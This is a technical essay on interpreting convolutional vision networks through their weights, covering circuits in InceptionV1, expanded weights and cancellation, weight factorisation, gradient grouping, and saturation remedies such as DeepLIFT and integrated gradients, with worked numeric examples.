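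An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc, so pieces that bend the wrong way lower the later detector's sum. If the early detector's orientation is close to the later one's but not the same, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two curves line up better.

The grids don't show how much of the curve has to be present. That depends on the bias, as it did for the invented car unit.

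*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* shows sixteen of these grids, connecting four early curve detectors to four later ones, with the orientations 90 degrees apart. Each early unit excites the later unit with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, and the whole pattern rotates from one later unit to the next. Convolution applies a unit's weights identically at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design ties one curve detector's weights to those of a rotated one. A mistaken label for one unit is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the sixteen grids together are better evidence than any single grid.

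The article also says that these four units were chosen for their clean weights and even spacing, and that in general one member of a family may have slightly different connections from the rest. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and tested the explanation by setting the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand.

The family of units may also be incomplete. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found additional curve features at orientations where no unit responds. These features are directions spread over several units, so a diagram with only units as nodes omits them.

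### Windows above wheels

The car detector in layer mixed4c responds to windows above wheels. Its inputs include detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

An invented example shows why the grids matter. The window detector's grid is 3 × 3, with 0.3 in each cell of the top row, 0 in the middle row and −0.2 in each cell of the bottom row. The wheel detector's grid is the same but upside down. If windows fill the top row and wheels fill the bottom row, each at an activation of 1, the two detectors contribute 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the rows are swapped, they contribute −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2. A simpler diagram that replaced each grid with its total, 0.3 for both, would show two equal positive links, and the reader would expect the unit to respond just as well to an upside-down car.

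*Visualizing Weights* also divides up the same weights by position instead of by parent. At offset $(i,j)$, the weights from all the parents form a direction in the earlier layer. One can construct an image that maximises

$$\sum_k W_{i,j,k,c}\,a_k$$

and put it in the cell for that offset. A 5 × 5 convolution then gives a square of 25 small pictures, and for the car unit they show windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. It is a compact overview. It also uses the weights from every parent, including those too small to earn a grid of their own.

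The method fails when one position has large weights from detectors of very different features. A unit that responds to dog heads facing either way has positive weights near the centre from detectors of left-facing and right-facing heads. One picture has to represent both, so it may show only one of them or a mixture that resembles neither. A polysemantic child causes the same problem. A separate grid for each parent would show the features separately. Inhibition is also hard to see in these pictures, because a picture without wheels looks much the same whether wheels inhibit the unit or are irrelevant to it.

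### Two pathways for dog heads

The curve and car diagrams cover a single step, but the dog-head circuit in Olah and colleagues spans four layers, so a reader can follow the weights through several steps towards one unit. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one set of units for dog heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Units at the end of the circuit have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head facing in either direction.

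In its simplest form, with $L$ and $R$ for the evidence that a head faces left or right, the arrangement is

$$l = \text{ReLU}(L - R), \quad r = \text{ReLU}(R - L), \quad d = \text{ReLU}(l + r)$$

If $L$ is 3 and $R$ is 0.5, then $l$ is 2.5, $r$ is 0 and the final unit $d$ is 2.5. Swapping $L$ and $R$ leaves $d$ at 2.5. If an image jumbles together the features of both directions, so that $L$ and $R$ are both 3, $d$ is 0. A unit that just added $L$ and $R$ would output 6 for that image, compared with 3.5 for the first. The real weights are less tidy, and Olah and colleagues claim only that the circuit has some of the properties of an XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

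The grids show detail that the formula lacks. Some units in each pathway respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights from head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. At the merging step, the positive regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts converge on the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training found this solution, since a unit could have detected heads facing either way by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

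According to a footnote, parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes, which bypass the left and right pathways. The diagram therefore shows one way in which the network recognises a dog's head, and the weights alone don't show how much the network relies on it. There is some evidence that the pathways affect the network's behaviour. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides from a talk, Olah reports that removing the right-facing detector of heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

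### The long tail of small weights

All of these diagrams leave out most of the connections. Olah and colleagues don't understand the role of the long tail of smaller connections into the curve detectors, but they judge that the early curves and lines matter most. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much small weights matter in general, though its authors suspect they could matter a lot because of polysemantic units.

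A child neuron's few largest weights may or may not account for most of its sum. Suppose a child has 256 parents, all with an activation of 1. Five parents have weights of 0.5, and the other 251 have weights of magnitude 0.02. The five large weights add up to 2.5. If the small ones are all positive, they add up to about 5 and outweigh the parents in the diagram. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically leave a total of magnitude 0.3 or so, because the size of such a sum tends to grow with the square root of the number of terms. A list of the five largest weights is the same in both cases. An easy improvement would be to print, next to the diagram, how much of the child's sum the drawn parents account for on a set of ordinary photographs.

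Hamblin and colleagues removed grids from all the layers that lead to a unit and checked how well the unit's activations on 2,000 images still correlated with the originals. For one unit in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, 13 grids out of 12,864 were enough for a high correlation. For other units, the correlation fell quickly as grids were removed. The small weights seem to matter little for some units and a great deal for others, so a clean diagram of one unit doesn't justify ignoring them in another. The researchers chose the 13 grids using a score based on gradients rather than weight size. Across the networks in the study, scores of this kind preserved the units better than weight size did.

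### What a few parents can establish

A weight diagram shows only how much the child's sum changes if one parent becomes more active at a certain offset and everything else stays the same. The change is the increase times the weight in that cell. This is only approximate if there is a bottleneck between the two layers, but unlike an attribution, it applies to every image. If the weights also form a pattern that makes sense, such as an arc for a curve detector, that is a reason to believe the labels given to the parent and the child.

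The diagram doesn't show that the parents in it are sufficient to activate the child, or that nothing else activates it. Hamblin and colleagues raise this objection to the car diagram, whose three grids leave out every other connection into the unit. They ask what justifies the choice and how much of the unit's behaviour would remain if only those three were kept. They add that explaining a car detector by a wheel detector moves the question back one layer, since the wheel detector needs an explanation too.

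Even the order of the parents is partly arbitrary. Multiplying one parent's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every later activation unchanged, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). But it also makes the parent's grids a tenth as strong, so the parent may drop out of the top five. Training doesn't usually produce such extreme differences in scale, but a weight of 0.3 from one parent may not matter as much as a weight of 0.3 from another. Rankings that also use the parents' activations on real images avoid this problem.

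### Hand-picked cases from one network

The curves, cars and dog heads all come from InceptionV1, a 2014 network, and were selected because they were clear. Olah estimates in the slides that the researchers understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, and a much larger share of those in the early layers. Distill, the online journal that published the series, describes its contents as early-stage exploratory research. The examples prove that some weights between hidden layers are readable, but they don't show what proportion are, because they weren't chosen at random.

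Olah and colleagues also suggested that the same circuits form in different networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, which is evidence about units. Showing that circuits recur would require finding matching units over several layers of each network and comparing the weights between them. Olah and colleagues later trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design, and *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* reports that it learned counterparts of the curve detectors and several other families. This confirmed a prediction about features, but the model had very poor accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether the grids of weights matched.

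Later studies of other networks have not quite answered the question. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared weights directly and found that, for a range of layers in VGG-type networks, the main directions of variation in the weights appear to be the same in networks trained on different sets of natural images. But these statistics describe a whole layer, so they could match even if no individual circuit did.

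Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found something like the merging of the dog-head pathways. ResNet18 adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. In about 18% of the channels in two of the blocks, the input responded to a small version of a pattern and the block's own computation to a larger one, so the sum responded to both. Removing these channels reduced accuracy on enlarged images slightly more than removing other channels did. Longon identified the channels from their responses to constructed images and left analysing the weights to future work.

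Analysing weights by hand is laborious, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes it as impractical for large models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes it as an open question whether researchers can recover faithful circuits made of connections in vision networks, then proposes a method for vision transformers.

The most direct recent attempt is by Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary network that imitates part of a vision transformer's computation using sparse features, and read the connections between features from its weights. To test these connections, they measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes after replacing the activations of each class's ten most strongly connected features with their averages. When they ranked features by the raw weights, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48 for CLIP,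 a model trained on images with captions, and from 0.70 to 0.60 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Replacing random features instead gave 0.66 for both models. Features with large weights therefore do matter, although the rise from 0.60 to 0.66 for CLIP suggests that the measurements are noisy. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active identified important features much better, lowering CLIP's accuracy to 0.22.

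These weights belong to the transcoder and only approximate the transformer's own computation. Each pair of features also has only one weight, whereas a convolution has a grid of them. Chen and colleagues' diagram for a photograph of a school bus includes wheels and windows among the parts leading to the bus. But it sums attributions for that one photograph over all positions, so it can't show whether the windows have to be above the wheels.

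## Combining several parents into one picture

When a diagram gives every parent its own grid, the reader has to combine them. A more compact diagram merges the parents into a single picture of what the child responds to. The oldest method adds the parents' pictures together. It works most naturally when the parents are in the first layer, because their weights are already images. Over more layers, adding the pictures can produce a blank picture for a unit that responds strongly.

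### Adding up the parents' filters

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 14 × 14 pixels. They wanted to compare its second layer with V2, an area of the brain's visual cortex. The 400 units in the first layer learned to detect short edges at different angles. The weights of such a unit form a small image, its *filter*. To picture a unit in the second layer, Lee and colleagues multiplied each parent's filter by the parent's weight to the child and added up the results:

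$$p = \sum_k v_k\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the filter of parent $k$, $v_k$ is the weight from that parent to the child, and $p$ is the child's picture. They showed each picture next to the filters of the few strongest parents.

For example, one parent might have weights of 1 along the top row of a 3 × 3 pixel image and 0 elsewhere, and another might have weights of 1 down the left column and 0 elsewhere. If both feed the child with a weight of 0.5, the combined picture is a corner, though neither parent detects corners. The weighted sum of their weights is 1 in the top left pixel, 0.5 in the rest of the top row and left column, and 0 everywhere else.

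The pictures in the study showed contours, corners and junctions. To check the units' responses, Lee and colleagues presented pairs of lines at many combinations of angles. The four units whose results they print responded most strongly when the lines lay along the filters of their strongest parents, at angles a reader could have predicted from the pictures.

The pictures don't show whether a unit needs both lines or responds to either one, because that depends on the bias, as it did for the invented car unit. The distinction matters for V2 itself, where an earlier study found some cells that respond to either of two lines and others that need a specific angle.

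The training procedure also made the pictures easier to produce. It kept most hidden units inactive on most inputs, and after training nearly all the second-layer weights were very small, with only a few strongly positive or negative. A few filters could therefore represent most of the sum. Erhan and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear how many filters to keep, and that a picture made from only those with the strongest weights can mislead because it ignores the rest of the layer. For their pictures of second-layer units, they chose 100 filters per unit by eye.

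They preferred optimised images to these sums, which looked similar but were less sharp, and to samples from a network that could generate images. The samples for a unit in the digit network sometimes fell into two groups, and their average then looked like two digits laid over each other. A weighted sum can overlay alternatives in the same way.

The resemblance between the sums and the optimised images has a mathematical explanation. The units in these networks used a *sigmoid*, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, where later networks use ReLU. If $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $W$ holds the parents' filters and $v$ the child's weights, the child computes $h = v^T\sigma(Wx)$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

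$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^T\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(Wx)\big)\,W$$

The term in the middle multiplies each parent's contribution by the slope of its sigmoid. That slope is 0.25 when the parent's sum is 0 and only about 0.018 when the sum is 4. If all the slopes are similar, the gradient points in roughly the same direction as $v^TW$, the weighted sum of the filters, so optimisation starts out towards the picture Lee and colleagues would have drawn. It departs from that picture as the slopes change, because the weighted sum doesn't include them.

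### Multiplying further layers together

For a whole layer of children, the weighted sums are the rows of a matrix product. If $W_1$ holds the weights from the pixels to the parents and $W_2$ those from the parents to the children, each row of $W_2W_1$ is the picture of one child. Another multiplication gives pictures for the third layer:

$$E = W_3W_2W_1$$

Lee and other colleagues did something similar in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), where the three layers learned edges, object parts and whole objects. According to Erhan and colleagues, Lee's team pictured each third-layer unit by combining the second-layer pictures, weighted by their connections to that unit, again keeping only the largest weights.

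The entries of such a product are the expanded weights introduced earlier. The product can start from the weights out of a hidden layer instead of from the pixels. It then connects the child to the units of that layer, which can be labelled with photographs in the same way as ordinary parents.

In a convolutional network the grids combine as well. Suppose $U$ holds the weights from an early layer to the parents and $V$ those from the parents to the child. If neither convolution skips positions, the expanded weight from early channel $k$ to child $c$ at offset $(s,t)$ is

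$$E_{s,t,k,c} = \sum_m\sum_{i,j} V_{i,j,m,c}\;U_{s-i,\,t-j,\,k,m}$$

The formula adds up every route from that position to the child. Two 3 × 3 convolutions give a 5 × 5 grid, and a third gives a 7 × 7 grid.

*Visualizing Weights* obtains expanded weights without writing out these sums, by computing gradients through a copy of the network in which every non-linear step is either removed or replaced with the closest linear one. For example, *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest activation in a small window, could become an average over the window. The program doesn't depend on how the network stores its weights, which helps with unfamiliar models.

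The weight matrices can also be multiplied forwards, from a hidden unit's layer to the output layer. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network* for networks with 16 outputs, and drew the resulting 16 numbers for each hidden unit as a 4 × 4 heatmap. They generated the training data from a graph they had designed, so they knew which seven patterns the hidden units should produce.

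One ordinary network with three hidden layers reproduced six of the seven patterns and produced no wrong ones. Another, trained on noisy data whose variables combined through logical ORs, reproduced four of the seven and produced at least three patterns that weren't in the graph. The first network's data had no noise and came largely from multiplying matrices, which favours a method that multiplies matrices. Both networks were trained with a penalty on the size of the weights. Without it, according to Young and colleagues, most of the first network's hidden units would have looked like static.

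### What the product leaves out

An expanded weight ignores the ReLU between the layers. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each parent that is active on input $x$ and a 0 for each parent that is not. The children's sums are then exactly

$$W_2D(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = W_2DW_1x + (W_2Db_1+b_2)$$

The bracket at the end collects the bias terms. Expanded weights leave it out and replace $W_2DW_1$ with $W_2W_1$, as if every parent were active. A longer chain has one $D$ matrix for each hidden layer, as in $W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1$, and expanded weights drop them all. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article about a family of units in InceptionV1, calls this "not a great approximation" of the model's behaviour, but defends expanded weights as a guide to what would have happened in later layers if the units in between had fired.

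The approximation can fail completely with only two parents and one child:

$$a=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad b=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad c=a+b$$

The child outputs the size of the difference between the two inputs, whichever is larger. The expanded weights are

$$W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two pixels, the picture of the child would be blank. Yet the child responds as follows:

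| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | True gradient, $W_2DW_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0), counting both parents as inactive |

Each input strongly affects the child, raising it in one situation and lowering it in the other. The product adds these two effects together. It describes the child when both parents are active, which never happens here because $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ cannot both be positive.

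Partial cancellation is harder to notice than complete cancellation, which leaves a suspicious blank. If the second parent's weight to the child is 0.6 instead of 1, the expanded weights are (0.4, −0.4), which look like a weak preference for the first input over the second. On the input (0, 1), a reader would expect −0.4 from the picture, and therefore no response, but the child outputs 0.6.

### A boundary detector with no visible inputs

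The same cancellation happens in InceptionV1. Layer mixed3a contains fifteen units that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes as responding to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. An in-focus hummingbird against a blurred background activates them, and so does a brushed metal case next to a shiny screen. Each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle.

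In the next layer, the unit mixed3b 345 detects vertical boundaries between objects. Its parents include high-low frequency detectors and detectors for edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. It receives strong excitation both from units that respond most to fine texture on the left and from units that respond most to it on the right, because an object can end on either side.

Suppose a fine-texture detector connects to one of these parents with a weight of 0.3 on the left and −0.3 on the right, and to its mirror image with the reverse. If both parents feed the boundary detector with a weight of 0.5, the expanded weight is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 on the left, and also 0 on the right. *Visualizing Weights* shows a real case with conv2d2 89, a unit two layers back. It strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors, but its expanded weights to mixed3b 345 are nearly zero. A reader would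 conclude that fine texture has no effect on the boundary detector, but it excites or inhibits the detector depending on what lies on the other side.

This probably happens in other units too. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest overall weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries, and later units often respond the same way whichever side has the fine texture. The simplified dog-head circuit in the previous section has the same form as the two-parent example, with the evidence for left-facing and right-facing heads in place of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its expanded weights are also zero. The same can happen to any unit that responds equally to opposite cases. Such units are common in a classifier because an object's class usually doesn't depend on which way it faces.

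One precaution is to add up the excitatory and inhibitory routes separately, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does when it approximates connections between non-adjacent layers. In the two-parent example, each input then has scores of +1 and −1 instead of the single 0 given by the ordinary product. The two scores distinguish an input with two strong, opposite effects from an input with none, but they don't show when each effect occurs.

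### Where the product helps

Expanded weights are more reliable when the routes from an early unit to the child have the same sign. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of mixed3b 208, which responds to an image patch with a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest parents all compare black and white with colour. Their common role as inputs to this unit is hard to see from the parents alone. The expanded weights from one layer further back show more clearly that the parents together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

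The missing ReLUs do less harm here, as an example shows. Suppose a colour detector inhibits each of five parents with a weight of −0.2 at the centre, and each parent excites the child with a weight of 0.3. The expanded weight is 5 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.3. On an image that activates only three of the parents, the true effect is 3 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.18, so the picture exaggerates the size of the effect but has the correct sign.

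The more common use is to skip bottleneck channels, as the grids in the previous section did. An approximate connection to a readable node may be worth the error if the alternative is a node nobody can label. The error is also easier to check over one narrow layer than over several wide ones, because fewer channels could affect the result.

*Visualizing Weights* finds that expanded weights over several layers often form smooth shapes, which it compares to electron orbitals. The article shows them for the connections from an early layer, conv2d1, to mixed3b 268, but leaves open how to interpret them. Some of the smoothness may come from the calculation itself, because combining convolutions adds up many shifted copies of the same grids, which tends to blur them, so a smooth shape is weak evidence that the network has learned anything smooth.

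### Grouping the parents before drawing them

Instead of adding all the parents together, one can look for groups of parents that do the same job. Each group gets one picture and one grid. *Weight factorisation* finds the groups by approximating the table of weights as a product of two smaller tables:

$$W_{i,j,k,c}\approx\sum_r S_{i,j,c,r}\,F_{r,k}$$

$F_{r,k}$ is the share of parent $k$ in group $r$. $S_{i,j,c,r}$ is the group's weight to child $c$ at offset $(i,j)$, so it serves as the ordinary grid. The InceptionV1 researchers use a version called *one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation*, in which the shares cannot be negative but the grids can contain both positive and negative weights.

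The rule about signs affects which groups appear. For example, suppose four parents have grids with only three cells, for left, centre and right. Two detect fine texture, with weights of (0.9, 0, −0.9) and (0.6, 0, −0.6). The other two detect smooth areas, with weights of (−0.4, 0, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0, 0.3). If negative shares were allowed, a single group with the grid (1, 0, −1) and shares of 0.9, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.3 would reproduce all twelve weights. Its picture would have to show both fine texture and the absence of smoothness. With non-negative shares, the factorisation needs two groups. The fine-texture group has the grid (1, 0, −1) and the smooth-area group has (−1, 0, 1), and a reader can recognise what each group means.

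The high-low frequency detectors separate in this way. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* factorises the weights connecting layer conv2d2 to six of them and obtains a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group. The five largest shares in the high-frequency group are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, so no single unit represents the whole group. The same two groups serve all six detectors, and only the grids differ. In each grid, the high-frequency group excites the detector where the low-frequency group inhibits it, and vice versa.

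The researchers also tested the labels. A constructed image of each group looked like a general high-frequency or low-frequency texture, but it might have shown one specific texture that the group responded to most strongly. So they generated patterns over a range of frequencies and orientations and measured each group's response. Orientation had little effect on either group, and each responded to the frequencies that matched its label. This is better evidence than the constructed image alone because it covers many inputs between the extremes.

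Similar groups also appeared in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a residual network, so the weights into these detectors have a similar form in different networks, at least over one step. Some of these models lack the bottleneck that InceptionV1 has between conv2d2 and mixed3a. That bottleneck could have produced InceptionV1's clean result by itself, because it squeezes the parents into a few channels and then applies a 3 × 3 grid to each, which is very close to what the factorisation does.

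The groups are still approximations. The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why constructed images of the detectors have those colours on the textured side. Another parent, conv2d2 181, detects a contrast between textures and already has a spatial layout. Its weights to the high-low frequency detector mixed3a 70 follow the pattern of the high-frequency group. If mixed3a 70 used the parent's layout, one would expect a stripe of positive weights down the middle of the grid. A picture of the group doesn't show that conv2d2 181 has a different specialism.

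*Visualizing Weights* names three costs of factorisation:

- The groups can be harder to understand than single units and may themselves be polysemantic. In a basic factorisation of a boundary detector, one group contains both kinds of high-low frequency detector. Both have positive weights along the same vertical line, so the factorisation puts them together although they prefer opposite images.
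- A group has no ReLU of its own. The network switches each parent on or off separately, so half the members of a group may be active while the other half are not. This makes it harder to work out what a group does on a given image.
- Each child may need different groups. Two diagrams then have no nodes in common, and it is difficult to join them into a larger one without converting the groups back into units.

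The last drawback is the most serious for anyone who wants to follow a chain up to a class. Jointly factorising the weights that feed into a family of related children, as the researchers did with the six detectors, reduces this problem.

Factorisation can also produce a quick picture of a child's weights without any labels. If there are three groups, one can colour their grids red, green and blue and overlay them to show all the child's parents in one small square. *Visualizing Weights* uses these squares to inspect ten units at a time in layer mixed4d. The squares show whether the weights have a clear layout, but not what the colours stand for. They also reveal unusual large-scale patterns, such as the horizontal bands in the last few layers' weights when a network averages each channel over all positions after the last convolution. The article calls this *weight banding*.

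### Optimising the previous layer

A different approach looks for the best combination of the parents' activations instead of adding up their weights. Olah calls this *decomposed feature visualisation* in the unpublished research note *Neuron Mechanics*. It adjusts the activations of an earlier hidden layer rather than the pixels, then makes a separate picture of each component of the result. If each position is one component, the output is a grid of small pictures.

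For the car detector in mixed4c, the result matches the position pictures in the previous section because the child's sum is linear in its parents' activations when the layers are adjacent. As with the first-layer units discussed earlier, the parent activations of a fixed norm that maximise this sum are proportional to the weights. Olah therefore describes this case as a way of visualising the weights.

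The result changes if the optimisation allows only activations that a ReLU can output, meaning non-negative ones. Suppose three parents have weights of 3, 4 and −2, and the activations must have a norm of 10. The best non-negative combination is (6, 8, 0). The parent with the negative weight is absent, so the picture can't show that it inhibits the child.

The approach is more useful when the layer being optimised lies further back, because the optimisation then runs through the actual ReLUs. In the two-parent example, with non-negative inputs of norm 1, the child's output is largest at (1, 0) and at (0, 1). Either input gives a clear picture, whereas the expanded weights give a blank one. A single run finds only one of these inputs, but several random starts, or the diversity term described earlier, would make finding both more likely. For a boundary detector, this would ideally produce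 one picture with fine texture on the left and another with fine texture on the right.

Such pictures need the same caution as other constructed images, because the optimisation can arrive at a combination of activations that no photograph produces. It also helps to show how strong each component is, since a picture of a nearly inactive position can look as vivid as any other. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* solves a similar problem in its pictures of a layer's activations by scaling each cell to the magnitude of the activations there, and the same scaling would work here.

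### Recovering the cases that cancel

If the expanded weights may have cancelled, the direct fix is to restore the missing matrix $D$. *Visualizing Weights* names three techniques for this but leaves them to a future article and reports no results.

The simplest is the gradient on a single example. The image determines which parents are active, and the gradient for that image is then $W_2DW_1$. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe the same operation for a whole network. On the way back from the output, each ReLU multiplies the gradient by 1 if the unit was active and by 0 if it was not. In the two-parent example, the gradient on the input (1, 0) is (1, −1), which correctly shows that the first input excites the child and the second inhibits it.

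For a ReLU network, such a gradient is exact for input changes small enough to leave the same units active. A gradient computed on an image with fine texture on one side can't show what happens when the texture is on the other side, so a diagram of a boundary detector needs at least two images, one for each case. The gradient also misses parents that are inactive but close to switching on, a problem related to saturation.

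*Guided back-propagation* avoids cancellation by discarding negative values at every ReLU on the way back, in addition to the usual multiplication by 1 or 0. If a child has two active parents with weights of 0.5 and −0.4, only the first contributes to the picture. The picture therefore leaves out the second parent's inhibition of the child. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues report that researchers adopted guided back-propagation at first, but that it later showed severe defects.

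The second technique finds the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units. Suppose an early unit reaches a child through three parents, and the products of the weights along the routes are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5. The expanded weight is their sum, 0.2. The gradient is 0.7 on an image that activates only the first two parents, and −0.5 on one that activates only the third. Displaying the largest and smallest values side by side shows that the early unit can strongly excite or inhibit the child.

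Adding up the positive products gives 0.7 without looking at any images, but this is only an upper limit. The first two parents may never be active together, in which case the most any image can produce is 0.4. Finding the true maximum requires a search over inputs. That search might find it on an image unlike any photograph, so it seems better to also report the largest gradient over a collection of photographs. A large value means only that a strong interaction is possible, and the interaction might occur on one photograph in a hundred thousand.

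The remaining technique collects the gradients on many examples and sorts them into groups. Suppose the gradient in the two-parent example is (1, −1) on five photographs, (−1, 1) on three, and (0, 0) on two. Each gradient is correct, but their average is (0.2, −0.2), which looks like a weak preference for the first input and describes none of the ten photographs. Sorting the gradients before averaging gives two clear pictures, one for the group of five photographs and one for the group of three.

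*Visualizing Weights* suggests factorising the gradients to find these groups. Gradients can be positive or negative, so they need to be prepared for non-negative factorisation. One option is to split each gradient into its positive and negative parts and treat them as separate columns. The user also has to choose the number of groups. Too few groups will combine opposite cases in one picture again, and too many will show the same case several times.

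Of the three techniques, grouping the gradients suits a diagram best, because it shows the alternatives and how often each occurs. A boundary detector would have two pictures side by side, each showing its own layout of fine and smooth texture and the number of photographs in its group. Unlike weights, which describe every possible input, these pictures depend on the collection of photographs. A collection in which the sharp object is always on the left would produce only one of the two pictures.

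## Dealing with saturation

A gradient computed on one photograph avoids the cancellation of opposite cases, but it measures only the effect of a very small change. The gradient is zero where small changes have no effect, even if the parents matter a great deal. Saturation can occur in three places in a chain, and each needs a different remedy. A child's response may have levelled off, so that its parents seem to contribute nothing. The probability of the class at the top may be so close to 1 that strong evidence hardly changes it. When a picture adds several parents together, some pixels may exceed the brightest value a screen can show.

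### A child that has stopped responding

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the flat response with a very small network. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the activations of two parents, the child outputs

$$c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - p_1 - p_2)$$

A single ReLU unit is flat only where its output is zero, so this child needs an intermediate unit, $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - p_1 - p_2)$. This unit inhibits the child, and its bias of 1 keeps it active by default. The parents inhibit the intermediate unit, so they raise the child by reducing its inhibition. Once $p_1 + p_2$ reaches 1, the intermediate unit outputs zero and the child can't rise any further.

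With both parents at 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so $h$ is 0 and the child is 1. A small change to either parent leaves $h$ at 0, so both gradients are 0. Ablating one parent at a time also has no effect. Without $p_1$, the sum is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the child is still 1. The child falls to 0 only if both parents are removed. A diagram that ranks parents by gradient, by gradient times activation or by single ablations therefore leaves out both parents and everything that feeds them, even though the two together cause the whole response.

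One sign of saturation is that the attributions don't add up to the change in the child's output. Here the two attributions total 0, but the parents raised the child by 1. Another test is to scale all the parents up together and plot the child's output. With both parents at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the child outputs 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the curve is flat over its second half. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, recommend the same kind of plot for whole images, scaled up from a blank image to the photograph.

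### Measuring from a reference

Shrikumar and colleagues' remedy, *DeepLIFT*, replaces the very small change in a gradient with a large one. It runs the network on the image and on a *reference*, an input that represents a neutral case, and records how much each activation differs between the two. It then divides the difference in the output among the inputs so that the shares add up exactly. In a weighted sum, each parent's share is its weight times its own difference. At a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, where a gradient would multiply by 0 or 1, DeepLIFT's *Rescale* rule multiplies by

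$$m = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z}$$

For the two-parent example, with both parents at 0 in the reference, the values are:

| | Reference | Image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z = 1 - p_1 - p_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \text{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $c = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each parent contributes −1 to the difference in $z$. The multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5, so each parent contributes −0.5 to the difference in $h$. The link from $h$ to the child has a weight of −1, so each parent contributes 0.5 to the rise in the child. The two contributions add up to 1, which is the full rise.

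The middle unit also gets a contribution of 1, although its activation on the image is 0. Gradient times activation always gives an inactive unit a contribution of 0. In a chain, the response may occur because a unit is inactive, and a diagram built with DeepLIFT can show that unit as switched off relative to the reference.

*Integrated gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reaches the same answer by another route. It moves in a straight line from a *baseline* $x'$, which plays the part of the reference, to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

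$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. The method normally starts from pixels, but it can also take a layer of parents as the input and the child as the output. In the example, both parents equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path. The gradient for each parent is 1 until $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the parent's change of 1 again gives 0.5 for each parent.

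A program can only compute the gradient at sample points along the path. With five samples, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 1 at two of them. Each parent then gets 0.4, and the total is 0.8 when it should be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 samples usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total and add samples if it is too far off.

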